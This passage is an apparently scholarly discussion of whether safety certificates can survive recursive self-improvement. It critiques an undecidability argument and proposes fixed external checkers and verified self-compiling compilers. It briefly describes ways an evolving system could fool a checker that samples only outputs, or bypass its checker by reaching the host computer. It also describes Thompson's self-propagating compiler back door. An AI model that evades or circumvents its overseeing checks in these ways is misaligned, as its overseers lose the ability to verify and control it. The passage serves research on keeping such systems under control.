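From the first three premises, Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether an update preserves its status as safe or unsafe. Rice's theorem applies because this preservation is itself a non-trivial property of what a program computes. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate, and that such a system is no longer general. By the fourth premise, adding supervisors only moves the problem to the supervisors.

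The first premise fails for a network with a fixed number of weights, inputs and steps, all stored at fixed precision. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle the question for any one finite system, but objects that the search may be intractable and that no algorithm covers finite systems of every size. A sound checker can still certify some finite systems. A network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, but bound propagation can cover a whole box of settings in one calculation. Even a network that grows without limit can pass a contraction test at each new size, if all sizes share one extended norm.

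Ordinary training violates the second premise because its updates depend on the weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b. The weights (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both return the input unchanged. A gradient step to increase the output changes each weight in proportion to the other. If the factor is 0.1, the weights become (1.1, 1.1) and (2.05, 0.7), so the two networks, which computed the same function before the step, now multiply their input by 1.21 and 1.435.

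If a sound checker keeps the old version in service unless it can certify the new one, no update can make a safe system unsafe, so the third premise fails. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes can keep the theorem from applying, though it also rules out some self-improvement.

Even if the first three premises hold, the conclusion does not follow, because the theorem covers all programs, while a system with a certificate is already known to be safe. In Gumbau Mezquita's own example, "safe" means answering every input, and the update deletes every answer except the one to input 0. Every program is unsafe after this update, so anyone can predict that a safe program will become unsafe. The undecidable question is whether the program was safe before the update.

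A system can also keep changing and stay certified. Suppose an update adds 2 to all of a program's answers, but makes the program run forever if its answer to input 0 is odd. This rule meets the second and third premises. A program that starts by answering 0 to everything will next answer 2, then 4, then 6. It never stops changing, and induction proves that it always answers.

The claim does hold for some update rules. If a program's answer to input 0 can be any code, and the update runs that code as the next version, then predicting whether the next version is safe is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program is safe. This supports the conclusion that no general test can predict safety when a system may choose any successor.

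**Simpler supervisors.** The fourth premise does not account for proof checkers, which can confirm a proof about a program without being able to find the proof or predict everything the program will do. A checker does not have to modify itself, so the chain of supervisors can end with it. Gumbau Mezquita proves that an evolving system can fool any checker that examines finitely many outputs at each stage and accepts whenever they are all correct. Like Uddin and colleagues' theorem on testing, this result does not apply to a checker that reads the weights or a proof.

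He warns that a new version put into use before its check ends runs uncertified until then, and this applies to every gate.

### A checker outside the system

*Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* proposes studying these questions with compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. A compiler is correct if every program it produces behaves like the source code it received. Since a compiler is a program, it can compile its own source code, perhaps into a faster version of itself.

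Suppose the original compiler has been proved correct. When it compiles its own source code, the result behaves as that source code specifies, so the result is also a correct compiler. By induction, the same holds for every later version. No version has to prove anything about itself or rely on another version's reasoning, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise. The CakeML compiler has achieved verified self-compilation.

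The proof would also rule out an attack that Ken Thompson described in 1984. He showed that a compiler can secretly insert a back door into another program, and the same trick into future versions of itself, without a trace in any source code. Such a compiler produces programs that do not behave like their source code, so it cannot satisfy the correctness theorem.

But the theorem covers only the property it states. A source program usually has many correct translations, and a compiler shared by several users could reveal one user's secret code through its choice of translation for another. It could also leak secrets through the time it takes. The proposed remedy is to have the system choose from a list of permitted behaviours, each fully determined and known to be safe. The full challenge is to build a verified compiler that compiles itself and searches many possible programs in parallel.

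For a neural network, the same approach needs a checker that the network cannot alter, a fixed property to check, and control over which version goes into service. Testing every version for contraction in the same norm fits this approach if the test runs outside the network. The guarantee then holds even if the network proposes its own edits and some are harmful.

A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on self-modifying agents, likewise prefers work that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm while the system the algorithm produces becomes very powerful. The commenter thinks the Löbian obstacle still matters for unrestricted self-improvement up to superintelligence.

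A fixed checker may eventually become too slow or too strict. An operator can safely replace it with a faster one after proving that the new checker accepts nothing the old one would reject, because any reason to trust the old checker then applies to the new one. A more permissive checker needs a new soundness proof, in a system that the operator has some other reason to trust.

The induction also assumes that the network cannot bypass the checker, for example by gaining access to the computer that runs it. A proof about the network's weights does not cover that assumption, so its justification has to come from computer security.
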